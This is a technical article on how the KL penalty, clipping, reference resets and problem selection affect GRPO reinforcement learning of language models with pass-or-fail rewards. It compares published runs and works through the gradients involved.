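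### Four versions of the run

Tattersall compared the baseline with three modified versions. All four started from the same model and ran for 24 hours. The table shows accuracy at the end of each run.

| Problem type | Untrained | Baseline | Zero β on uniform groups | DAPO package | Zero β and adaptive choice of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 digits | 89% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
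| 3 × 3 digits | 30% | 91% | 96% | 93% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 digits | 0% | 72% | 89% | 81% | 92% |
| 5 × 5 digits | 0% | 24% | 60% | 50% | 69% |
| 6 × 3 digits | 1% | 64% | 78% | 66% | 80% |
| Training prompts | – | 11,840 | 9,920 | 10,000 | 12,160 |

With β set to zero on uniform groups, the model did better on every type that the baseline had not already mastered, and the mid-run crash did not occur. This run made 310 updates and the baseline made 370, so extra training does not explain the gain. The run probably made fewer updates because the model wrote longer answers.

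ByteDance developed DAPO, a set of changes to GRPO, for larger models. Its dynamic sampling replaces uniform groups until the batch contains enough mixed ones. At the baseline's rate of uniform groups, collecting 32 mixed groups would take about 77 prompts. Uniform groups were more common early in training, and when Tattersall required 32 mixed groups, updates were so rare that accuracy stayed flat. The reported run required only eight.

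That run also dropped the KL penalty altogether, raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, and subtracted up to 0.5 from the reward for answers longer than 900 tokens. It beat the baseline on everything except two-digit problems, but did worse than the simpler zero-β rule on all five problem types. Tattersall mainly blames dynamic sampling, because collecting enough mixed groups can take a long time early in training, and suspects that looser clipping made the run unstable. The model's answers to five-digit problems soon averaged more than 800 tokens, close to the 1,024-token limit.

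### Choosing problems near the edge of the model's ability

Setting β to zero stops uniform groups from pulling the policy back, but the trainer still spends time generating them. Tattersall's last version tries to avoid them by choosing problem types based on recent results. The method borrows from the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs.

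After each group of eight, the problem type gets a score based on n, the number of correct answers:

score = 1 − |2n/8 − 1|.

The score is 1 when four answers pass, 0.25 when one or seven do, and 0 when all or none do. The trainer keeps a running average of the scores for each type, giving the newest score a weight of 20%. It reserves 2% of its choices for each of the 16 types and divides the remaining 68% in proportion to the averages. If one type has an average of 0.5 and all 16 averages add up to 2, the trainer chooses that type with probability 0.02 + 0.68 × 0.25, or 19%.

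For the first 960 prompts, the trainer chose problems evenly and only recorded scores. Once it began using the scores, it most often chose three-digit problems, then four-digit and eventually five-digit ones. Learning sped up most between prompts 1,000 and 3,000. The run also got through more prompts in 24 hours, probably because the model often rambles until it reaches the token limit on problems it has no chance of solving.

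The adaptive run's final gain over the zero-β run is uncertain. With 100 test problems, its nine-point lead on five-digit multiplication is only about 1.3 standard errors, and it scored two points lower on three-digit problems.

Results on competition mathematics also suggest a modest benefit from filtering problems. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compares training on a full set of problems with training only on those that the starting model solved at least once, but not every time, in eight attempts. The average benchmark score was 37.6 with the full set and 38.1 with the filtered set for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 46.7 and 47.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model. The default β in these experiments was 0.001, a tenth of Tattersall's, so filtering may have had less pull-back to prevent.

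The same work shows that a mixed group can be harmful. When the model was trained on a single geometry problem that it rarely solved, it learned to state the answer with no reasoning. Its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46 in 58 steps, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65% to 48%. Tattersall's score gives little weight to problems with so few passes, although it counts a lucky guess the same as a sound solution.

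Adaptive selection does not require a KL penalty. *LEEPS* (2026) also chooses prompts adaptively but sets β to zero throughout. *expo* (2026) proposes adjusting both the penalty's strength and the problems' difficulty during training.

### Did pull-back cause the crash?

Tattersall hypothesises that a stretch of uniform groups undid enough learning to reduce accuracy on the harder problems to zero. The zero-β run is consistent with this. Its 36-point lead on five-digit problems is more than five standard errors, too large to come from the choice of test problems.

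The difference between the runs may also be partly due to chance. The baseline and zero-β runs used the same training problems in the same order, but the sampled answers diverged as soon as the policies did. If the baseline crashed by chance, the training time it needed to recover could account for much of its lower final score. Repeating both runs with several random seeds would show how often each setting crashes.

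A long stretch of uniform groups is also unlikely in the middle of training. If each prompt's group had a 58.7% chance of being uniform, all 32 groups in a batch would be uniform about once in 25 million updates. The share of uniform groups varies during training, and at 90% about one batch in 30 would be entirely uniform. But Tattersall found the highest shares near the beginning and end of training, and the crash came in between. Pull-back could have started the crash only if the KL gradient outweighed the reward gradients in batches with many mixed groups.

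The KL penalty's pull toward the reference model could more easily have prolonged the crash. Once the policy stopped solving hard problems, there would have been more groups in which every answer failed, and the penalty would have made up a larger share of each update.

The DAPO run had no KL penalty, yet Tattersall describes its accuracy curves as unstable and stagnant, which suggests that pull-back is not the only source of instability. The crash might also be partly due to how the model was tested, since it always chose its most likely next token. Small models can get stuck repeating themselves when they choose tokens this way, although Tattersall saw this mostly early in training.

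A log of the KL divergence would help settle the question. The divergence should fall when the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference, whereas it often jumps during a breakdown. A policy that had returned all the way to the reference would also have dropped to about 30% on three-digit problems, and Tattersall does not mention such a drop.

The model's answers give only indirect support. The baseline's answers were shorter than those from the other runs and, after the first sentence, were almost entirely numbers and symbols. On 27,953 × 68,959, it split the second number into its digits and made two mistakes, one of them when multiplying by 9. The adaptive model replaced 9 with 10 − 1, used other similar subtractions, and got the right answer. Tattersall says the weaker penalty left the model free to do this, but the adaptive model also practised on different problems.

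Even if the KL penalty was responsible, the improvement may have come from a weaker penalty overall rather than from removing it on uniform groups. Setting β to zero on 58.7% of prompts reduces its average from 0.01 to about 0.004. A run with β = 0.004 on every prompt would help distinguish the two explanations. A run with β = 0 throughout, and no other changes, would test the penalty itself. Without these comparisons, Tattersall's conclusion that the KL term is the "dominant training lever" for small models with binary rewards is too strong.

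### Runs that recorded the divergence

An experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model gives better evidence that a small penalty can reverse learning. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) first trained the model with β = 0.001. They then continued training from the same checkpoint twice, once with β still at 0.001 and once with β set to zero. With the penalty, the KL divergence fell rapidly towards zero, and accuracy on a set of competition problems improved little after that. They therefore left the penalty out of their released models.

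This comparison varies only β and includes a KL curve, which Tattersall's does not. It does not show that uniform groups caused the pull-back. He, Liu and colleagues normally discard these groups because they increase the relative weight of the KL term, but their formula for this test appears to apply the penalty to the whole batch.

The length of the answers may explain why such a small coefficient had so much effect. An answer's divergence is the sum over its tokens. If the average is 0.05 per token, a 10,000-token answer has a divergence of 500. Multiplying by the coefficient of 0.001 gives a penalty of 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. For a 200-token answer, the penalty would be only 0.01.

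*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* also tracked the divergence on 190 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had always passed or always failed in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, so the KL term dominated the updates. The paper concludes that such problems mainly restrain the policy.

A Hugging Face forum post, *Format Reward Function in GRPO Training Doesn't Stabilise*, describes what may be a milder case. Its author trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as Tattersall, with groups of four and a reward for correct formatting. The format reward rose quickly, then levelled off near 0.96, although supervised training had brought it to almost 100%. The author suspects a cycle in which all four answers pass, the penalty pulls the policy back, and errors return until the reward corrects them. This is plausible, because at a 96% success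 rate all four answers would pass in 85% of groups. However, the author did not report a KL curve or a run without the penalty, and random sampling could also explain a few formatting errors.

Many projects avoid the problem by removing the penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO and several others that left it out and still performed well. It also lists Light-R1 and Logic-RL, which kept the penalty and improved substantially. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) notes that many recent methods omit the penalty and rely on clipping. Removing it is also risky, since GRPO without a KL term collapsed under sparse rewards in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026).

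### Can the optimiser strengthen a weak pull?

At β = 0.01 the KL gradient may look too small to matter beside advantages of around 1. The optimiser could make it matter more. Tattersall did not test this, so the argument here is an inference from the formula for Adam, the method on which AdamW is based. Adam changes each weight by

step = learning rate × m / √v,

where m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

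If a weight's only gradient comes from the KL term and stays steady, m and √v are equal in size, and the weight moves by the full learning rate at every update. Cutting β from 0.01 to 0.001 would shrink m and √v by the same factor and leave the step unchanged.

Most weights also receive reward gradients, which are larger and noisier. Suppose these have a typical size of 1 and a random sign, while the KL gradient is always 0.05 in the same direction. The reward gradients now determine v, so the KL term moves the weight by only about 5% of the learning rate per update. Over 400 updates, this adds up to 20 times the learning rate. The random moves mostly cancel, leaving a typical displacement of about the same size. Useful reward gradients do not cancel completely, so this example exaggerates the penalty's share, but it shows how a small, consistent gradient can matter over a run of 370 updates.

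This explains a slow drag better than a sudden crash. With Tattersall's setting, v averages over roughly the last 1,000 updates, which is longer than the whole run. If 20 updates with only a KL gradient followed 200 ordinary ones, √v would still be about 95% of its earlier level, and each step would remain near 5% of the learning rate. Adam would enlarge the KL gradient quickly only in weights that had previously received little reward gradient.

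### What the penalty's gradient measures

GRPO estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens and then differentiates the estimate. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) show that this generally gives the wrong gradient, even when the estimate is correct on average. Changing the weights changes both the estimate for a given answer and how often the policy produces that answer, but automatic differentiation captures only the change in the estimate.

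Three estimates of the KL divergence are commonly called k1, k2 and k3, and GRPO uses k3. The table compares them for a policy that gives two answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the reference model gives each 0.5. The last column is the average gradient with respect to the first answer's score. A positive value means training makes this answer less likely.

| Measure | Formula for a sampled answer | Average value | Average gradient |
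|---|---|---|---|
| Exact KL divergence | – | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| k1 | ln(π/πref) | 0.37 | 0 |
| k2 | ½ · [ln(π/πref)]² | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| k3 | q − ln q − 1 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

Differentiating k2 gives the right gradient, even though k2 estimates the wrong value. Differentiating k1 produces only random noise that averages to zero. In a small experiment by Tang and Munos, a policy trained to minimise k1 this way drifted further from its target. This noise remains even when the policy equals the reference, so with k1 in the loss, a model that fails every answer from the start would change at random instead of staying the same.

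The k3 gradient is the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(πref ‖ π). Both divergences are smallest when the policy equals the reference, so the pull-back derivation still holds, but the strength of the pull differs. In the table, k3's pull is twice the exact value. If the reference had given the first answer a probability of one in a million, the gradient would be 0.90 for k3 and 1.44 for the exact divergence. The claim in Verma's book that k3 in the loss "barely regularizes" is therefore not true in general.

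Long answers introduce a further error because GRPO adds up separate estimates for each token and ignores how early tokens affect later ones. Tang and Munos show that a loss built this way gives at best part of the gradient for the whole answer.

Two papers correct the gradient at each token. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) multiplies k3 by a probability ratio that equals 1, which leaves the value unchanged but adds the missing part of the gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a version that has the value of k3 but the gradient of k2.

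### Moving the penalty into the reward

Another way to get the correct gradient is to subtract β times k1 from each answer's reward and leave the loss unchanged. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other arrangements by training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics, with β between 0.05 and 1.

| Placement | Average gradient | Training |
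|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Wrong | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss, as in GRPO | Wrong | Stable |

A badly implemented KL penalty can therefore cause a collapse by itself. With β = 0.05, using k1 in the reward also gave better results than using k3 in the loss. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on science subjects outside the training data. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they were 16% and 4%. In both stable arrangements, smaller values of β gave higher accuracy.

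For this reason, Verma recommends putting the KL term in the reward. With standard GRPO, however, that could make pull-back much worse. Suppose all eight answers fail with a reward of −1 and β is 0.01. If k1 is 3 for four answers and 5 for the other four, their rewards become −1.03 and −1.05. The mean is −1.04 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half the answers had passed. A β of 0.0001 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels β.

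Shah and colleagues avoided this effect because their algorithms, including Dr. GRPO, do not divide by the standard deviation. Contrary to Verma's recommendation, *ARES* (2025) keeps the penalty in the loss, arguing that adding it to the reward makes the advantages noisier. A trainer who wants k1 in the reward can either stop dividing by the standard deviation or identify uniform groups from the pass-or-fail results before adding the penalty.

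## Runs in which a KL penalty prevented collapse

In one controlled experiment, GRPO collapsed without a KL penalty and kept learning with one. That penalty measured divergence from the policy that generated the latest batch of answers, whereas the penalty in the multiplication runs measured it from the starting model. In a much longer run, NVIDIA penalised divergence from a reference policy that it periodically replaced. The choice of reference policy may explain much of the disagreement about whether the penalty helps.

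### Reversing a string with and without the penalty

*Target Policy Optimization* proposes a replacement for GRPO. For comparison, its author, Jean Kaddour, tested GRPO with and without a KL term. The model was a two-layer transformer trained from scratch, not a pretrained language model. It read a string of 7 to 10 binary symbols and earned a reward only if it wrote the entire string correctly in reverse.

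Random guessing succeeds once in 128 attempts at length 7 and once in 1,024 at length 10. Each batch held eight rollouts for each of 100 strings, so at length 10 the first batch would contain no success in almost half of runs. The trainer made four passes over each batch, and β was 0.04. The table shows the share of strings with at least one mistake at the end of training, averaged over 20 random seeds.

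| String length | GRPO, β = 0.04 | GRPO, no KL | PPO, clipping only | Target Policy Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% | 12.0% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% | 26.3% | 8.6% |
| 9 | 30.0% | over 95% | 90.6% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 50.4% | over 95% | over 95% | 7.4% |

Without the penalty, GRPO's error rose during training, which suggests that the policy broke down rather than learned slowly. In a second set of GRPO runs, apparently with the same settings, the error rate at length 7 was 9.6% with the penalty and 78.1% without it. The penalty's effect is much larger than the difference between the two sets, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

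In these runs, the trainer reset the reference policy at every new batch to a snapshot of the model that generated the batch. A randomly initialised model has no skills worth preserving, so Kaddour had no reason to hold it near its starting point. The experiment is therefore evidence for limiting how far a policy moves on one batch of data, but not for a penalty towards a pretrained model.

A snapshot penalty also has no effect until the policy has moved away from the snapshot. Kaddour varied the number of passes in a related set-up, with strings of 8 symbols and groups of 32. GRPO's error was 4.3% with one pass, 37.6% with two, 6.3% with four, 3.3% with eight and 1.1% with sixteen. If each pass is a single update, the one-pass runs learned well with effectively no KL penalty, so sparse rewards alone did not make the penalty necessary. The 37.6% error with two passes shows that the penalty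 did not guarantee stability.

Kaddour and Tattersall both removed the KL penalty on uniform groups, with opposite results. When Kaddour dropped these groups from the loss entirely, including their KL term, GRPO's error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. When Tattersall switched off only the penalty, accuracy on multiplication improved. The penalties used different references, which may explain the difference. Tattersall's pulled the model towards its untrained state and could undo everything it had learned, whereas Kaddour's could undo only the changes since the latest batch, some of which were probably harmful.

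Kaddour's own method includes a similar restraint. It multiplies each answer's old probability by the exponential of its standardised score, rescales the results within the group, and trains the policy to match them. If eight answers start out equally likely and only one passes, the target raises that answer's share of the group from 12.5% to 75%. Once the policy reaches the target, the gradient is zero. Leaving the old probabilities out of the formula raised the error at length 10 from 7.4% to over 99%.

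Kaddour also trained language models of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, but did not compare GRPO with and without a KL penalty on them.

### Why repeated updates need a restraint

Generating answers is slow, so trainers often make several updates from each batch. The first update changes the policy, but later updates still use the advantages calculated for the earlier version's answers, so they push the same answers in the same directions. When only a few answers in a batch pass, each extra update puts more weight on those few.

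Clipping limits this for some tokens, depending on the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated the answer. The table shows the push on one token's log-probability at several ratios, with an advantage of +1 in a passing answer and −1 in a failing one. A positive push makes the token more likely. The clipping range is 0.2, β is 0.04, and the KL column uses GRPO's usual estimate with the rollout policy as the reference.

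| Ratio | Reward push, passing answer | Reward push, failing answer | KL push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.04 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.013 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 | −0.036 |

In a passing answer, clipping removes a token's reward gradient once its probability ratio exceeds 1.2, but it does not bring the ratio back down. The optimiser's momentum can still raise the ratio, as can updates for other tokens, which share the same weights. The token's KL gradient is small, but at that point the token has no reward gradient to offset it. The same is true of every token in a group whose answers all pass or all fail.

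Clipping does not limit the push against a token in a failing answer if that token has become more likely since the policy wrote it. GRPO uses the lower of the clipped and unclipped reward terms, which in this case is always the unclipped one. The push therefore grows with the ratio of the token's current probability to its original probability, and at a ratio of 10 it is ten times its normal size. The push is in the right direction, but a handful of such tokens can dominate an update. The KL push is negligible by comparison, so the penalty can help only by stopping ratios from growing that large.

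### What clipping can replace

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CPGD*, blame this gap for collapses in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems with images. None of their main runs penalised divergence from the starting model. Ordinary GRPO collapsed partway through training, as did GRPO without clipping. GRPO stayed stable when they added a KL penalty, which they call "policy drift", towards the rollout policy. It also stayed stable when they capped the ratio at 3 in failing answers, so a KL penalty was not the only way to prevent collapse. However, tokens in failing answers whose ratio exceeds the cap get no correction.

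They also tried removing the ratio from the loss. Training no longer collapsed in the same way, but without clipping the model learned to write little more than the tag that opens its reasoning, which was enough to earn a reward for correct formatting. Clipping prevented this, but a policy-drift penalty did not.

The table gives the average score on six benchmarks, scaled so that the untrained model scores 1.00. All five versions leave the ratio out of the loss.

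| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| No clipping, no KL | 0.89 |
| Policy drift only | 0.86 |
| Clipping only | 1.11 |
| Clipping and policy drift (CPGD) | 1.11 |
| CPGD with a penalty towards the starting model | 1.05 |

With clipping in place and the ratio removed, policy drift did not raise the score. The penalty towards the starting model lowered the score, and Liu, Meng and colleagues conclude that such a constraint holds back learning. However, nearly all of the drop came from one benchmark, and two of the six scores rose slightly.

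Clipping and the KL penalty also have different effects in theoretical work. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that when updates are small enough, clipping never becomes active, so it cannot limit slow drift. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find that clipping limits the influence of answers with extreme ratios, while the KL penalty determines the target policy. They advise tuning the two together, with a narrower clipping range when the penalty is stronger.

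### NVIDIA's long run with a changing reference

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), NVIDIA's attempt to keep a small model improving long after most runs have ended. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason. Their training took about 16,000 GPU-hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 H100 processors.

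Only the 40,000 mathematics and 25,000 science problems had pass-or-fail rewards. Rewards for the 24,000 programming problems depended on the share of tests passed, and the 37,000 logic puzzles and 10,000 instruction-following tasks also had graded rewards. The trainer discarded uniform groups and made four updates from each batch of rollouts. The KL coefficient was 0.0001, a hundredth of Tattersall's.

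A comparison of the first stages of training suggests that even this small penalty slowed narrowing. Entropy dropped sharply and stayed low with β at 0, but stayed higher when only β was changed, to 0.0001. Looser upper clipping and an adaptive entropy bonus also helped, and the final recipe combined the KL penalty with looser clipping.

The penalty alone did not keep training stable. When the NVIDIA team extended the first run, the model's score on a programming benchmark fell sharply. At other times progress levelled off while the KL divergence jumped. The team responded with a "hard reset", which made a recent copy of the policy the new reference and cleared the optimiser's running averages. Training took eight runs in all.

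| Run | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers of up to about 8,000 tokens | Scores rose, then fell near the end |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores rose again |
| 3 | Instruction-following tasks added | Answers suddenly grew longer as the model repeated itself and failed to stop |
| 4–5 | Penalty for answers that do not end properly | Answers became somewhat shorter, then gains levelled off |
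| 6–7 | 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 16, with two hard resets | Scores rose again |
| 8 | Answers of up to about 16,000 tokens, 16 rollouts | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

The final model beat the starting model by about 15 percentage points on mathematics, 14 on programming, 25 on science questions and 55 on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model put its answers in a box instead of between the requested tags.

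Run 2 is the best evidence for resets, since it used the same settings as the run that had faltered. However, it replaced the reference policy and cleared the optimiser's averages at the same time, and clearing the averages alone might have restored progress. The later resets coincided with more rollouts, so their effect is harder to judge.

### What a reset does to the penalty

Immediately after a reset, the policy and the reference are identical, so the divergence is zero and the penalty has no effect at first. The model can then move away from its new starting point with little penalty. The penalty no longer depends on the original model.

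According to the formula for the best policy, with pass-or-fail rewards each reset lets training multiply the odds of success by up to another factor of e^(1/β). In the one-in-a-million example with β = 0.1, the best policy passes about 2% of the time. When that policy becomes the reference, the new best policy passes 99.8% of the time. After n stages, the limit is the same as for a single run with the original reference and a coefficient of β/n.

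If a policy has stopped giving one of its correct answers by the time a reset makes it the reference, the penalty no longer favours that answer and starts to discourage its return. Resetting after a collapse, instead of going back to a healthy checkpoint, would therefore penalise the model for moving away from its collapsed state.

The NVIDIA team introduced resets because the KL term "may increasingly dominate the loss" and shrink the updates. This explanation is doubtful at β = 0.0001. At a divergence of 0.05 per token, as in the Skywork example, the penalty on an 8,000-token answer would be only 0.04, against a reward of 1. The KL term can also make up most of the logged loss without dominating the update. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, so the reward part of the loss can be close to zero even when its gradient is large.

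Huang and colleagues give a more general argument for resets. They consider a starting model that needs no more than six attempts, on average, to produce a best answer. They prove that training with a fixed reference can still make best answers extremely rare before it makes them common, even as the average reward rises. This can happen when a common answer with a good reward gains probability faster than a rarer answer with the best reward. A penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly perfect final policy does little until the best answers have almost vanished.

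With resets, the penalty can be strong at every stage because each stage needs only a small improvement. Huang and colleagues prove that several algorithms of this kind avoid the extreme delay under simplifying assumptions, such as a model that adjusts weights on top of fixed features.

Their proof of failure does not carry over to a single prompt with a pass-or-fail reward. In that case the average reward equals the success probability, so one cannot rise while the other falls. The proof could apply to ProRL's graded rewards. But in the theory, β should be around 1 when rewards lie between −1 and 1, which is 10,000 times ProRL's value. At β = 1, each stage multiplies the odds of success by only 2.7, so a one-in-a-million chance would take 14 stages to reach 50%. ProRL's success is therefore weak support for combining a strong penalty with resets.

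*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares reference resets with keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to β/i in stage i. In theory both lead to the same best policy, but resets worked better. The paper attributes this to a fresh reference keeping the policy in a region where the reward is reliable. The reward came from a learned model that predicts human preferences, so the advantage may be smaller when a program checks the answers.

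### The case for dropping the penalty

Two papers from March 2025 helped make β = 0 a common choice. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, argues that the original reason for the KL penalty disappears when a program checks the answers. In training from human preferences, a learned model supplies the reward, and its predictions become unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. The penalty keeps the policy close to answers the reward model can judge reliably. A program that checks a sum is just as accurate on unfamiliar answers.

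*DAPO* (2025) adds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it began. On this view, the KL penalty discourages the change that training is meant to produce. When rewards are sparse, the penalty can also undo learning by pulling the model back towards the reference model. Dropping the penalty saves the memory and computation that a reference model needs, although a small model trained with LoRA already avoids storing a second copy.

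A model may also stay close to its starting point without a penalty. Lambert cites research which found that many policies can solve a new task, and that reinforcement learning tends to reach one with a low KL divergence from the original model. The model learns from its own answers, so it is less likely to move far from the original than when it imitates text it didn't write.

Without a KL term, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to 43.3% on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, in 27 hours on eight A100 processors. *DAPO*, which also removes the term, reports 50% on the same test for a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO. These scores show that training can succeed without the penalty, but neither comes from an experiment that varied only the KL coefficient β. *DAPO* lists the gain from each of its other changes but not from removing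 the KL term.

Direct comparisons offer some support for dropping the penalty. In the Skywork comparison, a β of 0 did better than 0.001, and the CPGD model scored lower when penalised for moving away from its starting point. The NVIDIA team replies that dropping the penalty suits models without supervised training, and that a model that already reasons well has more to lose. NVIDIA's coefficient was also a tenth of Skywork's, so the two results are compatible.

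All of these arguments concern the starting model. An accurate checker does not make old advantages fit a policy that has since changed. *DAPO* made 16 updates from each batch of rollouts without a KL term, which shows that clipping can be enough for a large model. However, it used each answer only once, while Kaddour's runs used each one four times.

*DAPO* also had to adjust the clipping, because entropy fell quickly in early runs. With a clipping range of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops the reward from raising it further, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. Rare tokens therefore gain probability slowly. Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 kept entropy higher.

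### Tool use brings regularisation back

According to Lambert, regularisation has returned as models learn to use tools, but recent recipes limit drift from the policy that generated the data. A task may now take more than 20 turns, and some systems keep updating the model during a rollout, so an answer may no longer match the policy well by the time the trainer uses it. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can also assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights.

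Lambert helped develop TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, and gives it as an example. Training was stable on tasks of fewer than five turns, and instability grew worse beyond ten. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to 0. GLM-5's developers also dropped the penalty, to speed up learning.

Several newer methods discard unreliable tokens instead. One of them, DPPO, measures how much a token's probability has changed rather than the ratio of the new probability to the old. A token that goes from 0.0001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 10, but its probability has risen by only 0.0009. A token that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 has a ratio of only 1.8, but its probability has risen by 0.4. DPPO therefore constrains the common token more strongly than the rare one, which is the reverse of ordinary clipping.

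A recipe without a KL term may still restrain the policy. Lambert lists Moonshot AI's Kimi models among those with no KL penalty, but Huang and colleagues point out that the training objective for Kimi K1.5 and K2 has an effect similar to that of a penalty. For each answer, it compares the probabilities under the new policy and a recent one, and fits the logarithm of their ratio to the answer's reward minus the average reward. A large move away from the recent policy therefore counts as an error unless the reward justifies it.

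### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Kaddour repeated every setting many times but did not test β on a language model. NVIDIA varied only β in a language model, but only to study entropy, and used partly graded rewards. A more decisive experiment would compare three settings on one model of about 1.5 billion parameters, trained on a purely pass-or-fail task: no penalty, a penalty towards the starting model, and a penalty towards the rollout policy. Each setting would be run with one and with four passes over every batch.

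If a KL penalty helps by limiting the damage from reused data, a penalty towards the policy that generated the rollouts should have no effect with one update per batch and a larger effect with more updates. If it helps by preserving the starting model's abilities, a penalty towards the starting model should help even with one update per batch, and should raise pass@k on problems that model could already sometimes solve.

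Resets need a separate test. A trainer could start four runs from the same stalled checkpoint, replacing only the reference model in one, clearing only the optimiser's running averages in another, doing both in the third, and doing neither in the fourth. If training recovered after only the optimiser's averages were cleared, that would mean the old reference model was not the obstacle.

Each setting would need several random seeds. A setting that breaks down in half its runs has a 50% chance of looking stable in a single run, but only about a 3% chance of looking stable in all five of five runs. The same β can also produce very different amounts of drift. The first work on training language models from human preferences therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β to reach it. Lambert notes that runs with different seeds then ended at the same distance from the reference, which made them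 easier to compare.

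## A model that learns always to abstain, and why the KL penalty does not bring it back

A KL penalty can be large and still barely move the policy. In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could decline to answer questions. Within ten updates it had almost stopped answering, even on questions it still got right about 95% of the time when forced to answer. They attribute the penalty's weak effect to a factor in both the reward gradient and the KL gradient that approaches zero when a model nearly always abstains.

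### A scoring rule with three outcomes

To discourage guessing, a correct answer earns +1, a wrong answer earns −λ, and abstaining earns 0. The third outcome means the reward is not strictly binary, but the case is still relevant to binary rewards because training ends with every rollout in a group earning the same reward. By then the policy has narrowed to one output, abstaining, and it stalls there. The average reward has risen from a negative number to zero, so the reward curve looks like progress.

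If the model would answer a question correctly with probability q, answering earns on average

m = q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when q is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 82% for λ = 4.5. With that penalty, answering gains an average of 0.725 on a question the model gets right 95% of the time and loses an average of 3.125 on one it gets right 25% of the time.

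Suppose a fifth of the training questions are easy and the rest are hard. The best policy answers the easy ones and abstains on the hard ones. But if the model can change only how often it answers overall, each answer loses 2.355 on average, so the model does better by never answering.

### Two gradients with one factor in common

Let the model answer with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is a learned number. The slope of this curve, σ'(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), is 0.25 at v = 0 and close to zero when v is very high or very low. The expected reward is σ(v) · m, so its gradient is σ'(v) · m.

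The usual reverse KL penalty compares σ(v) with the starting model's σ(v₀). Its derivative with respect to the probability of answering is the difference in log-odds, v − v₀. The chain rule then gives

dKL/dv = σ'(v)(v − v₀).

The table uses v₀ = 3, so the model initially answers 95% of the time, and m = −2.355. The last column is for the forward KL, which takes the starting model as its first argument and has the gradient σ(v) − σ(v₀).

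| v | Chance of answering | Reward gradient | Reverse KL | Reverse KL gradient | Forward KL gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | −0.106 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.589 | 0.86 | −0.75 | −0.45 |
| −4 | 1.8% | −0.042 | 2.90 | −0.12 | −0.93 |
| −8 | 0.03% | −0.0008 | 3.04 | −0.004 | −0.95 |

The trainer raises the reward and lowers the KL, so a negative reward gradient pushes v down and a negative KL gradient pushes it back up. At v = −8 the reverse KL is almost at its maximum of 3.05, but its gradient is only about −0.004. Someone reading a log of the divergence would see that the policy was far from its starting point, but not that the penalty had almost stopped correcting it.

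The shared factor multiplies both forces, so it does not change which is stronger. They balance at v = v₀ + m/β, which is about −232 for β = 0.01. The penalty is the weaker force because β is small compared with the loss from answering. Abstaining completely adds a KL term of only 0.03 and avoids an average loss of 2.24.

The factor matters more for recovery. If answering became worthwhile later, v would at first rise at a speed proportional to e^v, so returning from −8 would take about 55 times as long as returning from −4.

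A KL penalty can even add to the collapse. In a full language model, the penalty also covers the wording of answers, but only when the model answers. If its answers have drifted from the reference model's, the model can reduce the penalty by abstaining. Che and colleagues found this effect to be small in simulation.

### The collapse law

The one-variable example also shows how fast the policy collapses. Once answers are rare, σ'(v) is roughly e^v, so v falls at a rate of 2.355 · e^v if β is negligible. After training time t, the chance of answering is then about 1/(2.355t). Each answer loses 2.355, so the average reward is about −1/t. Training ten times as long therefore brings both the chance of answering and the average reward about ten times closer to zero.

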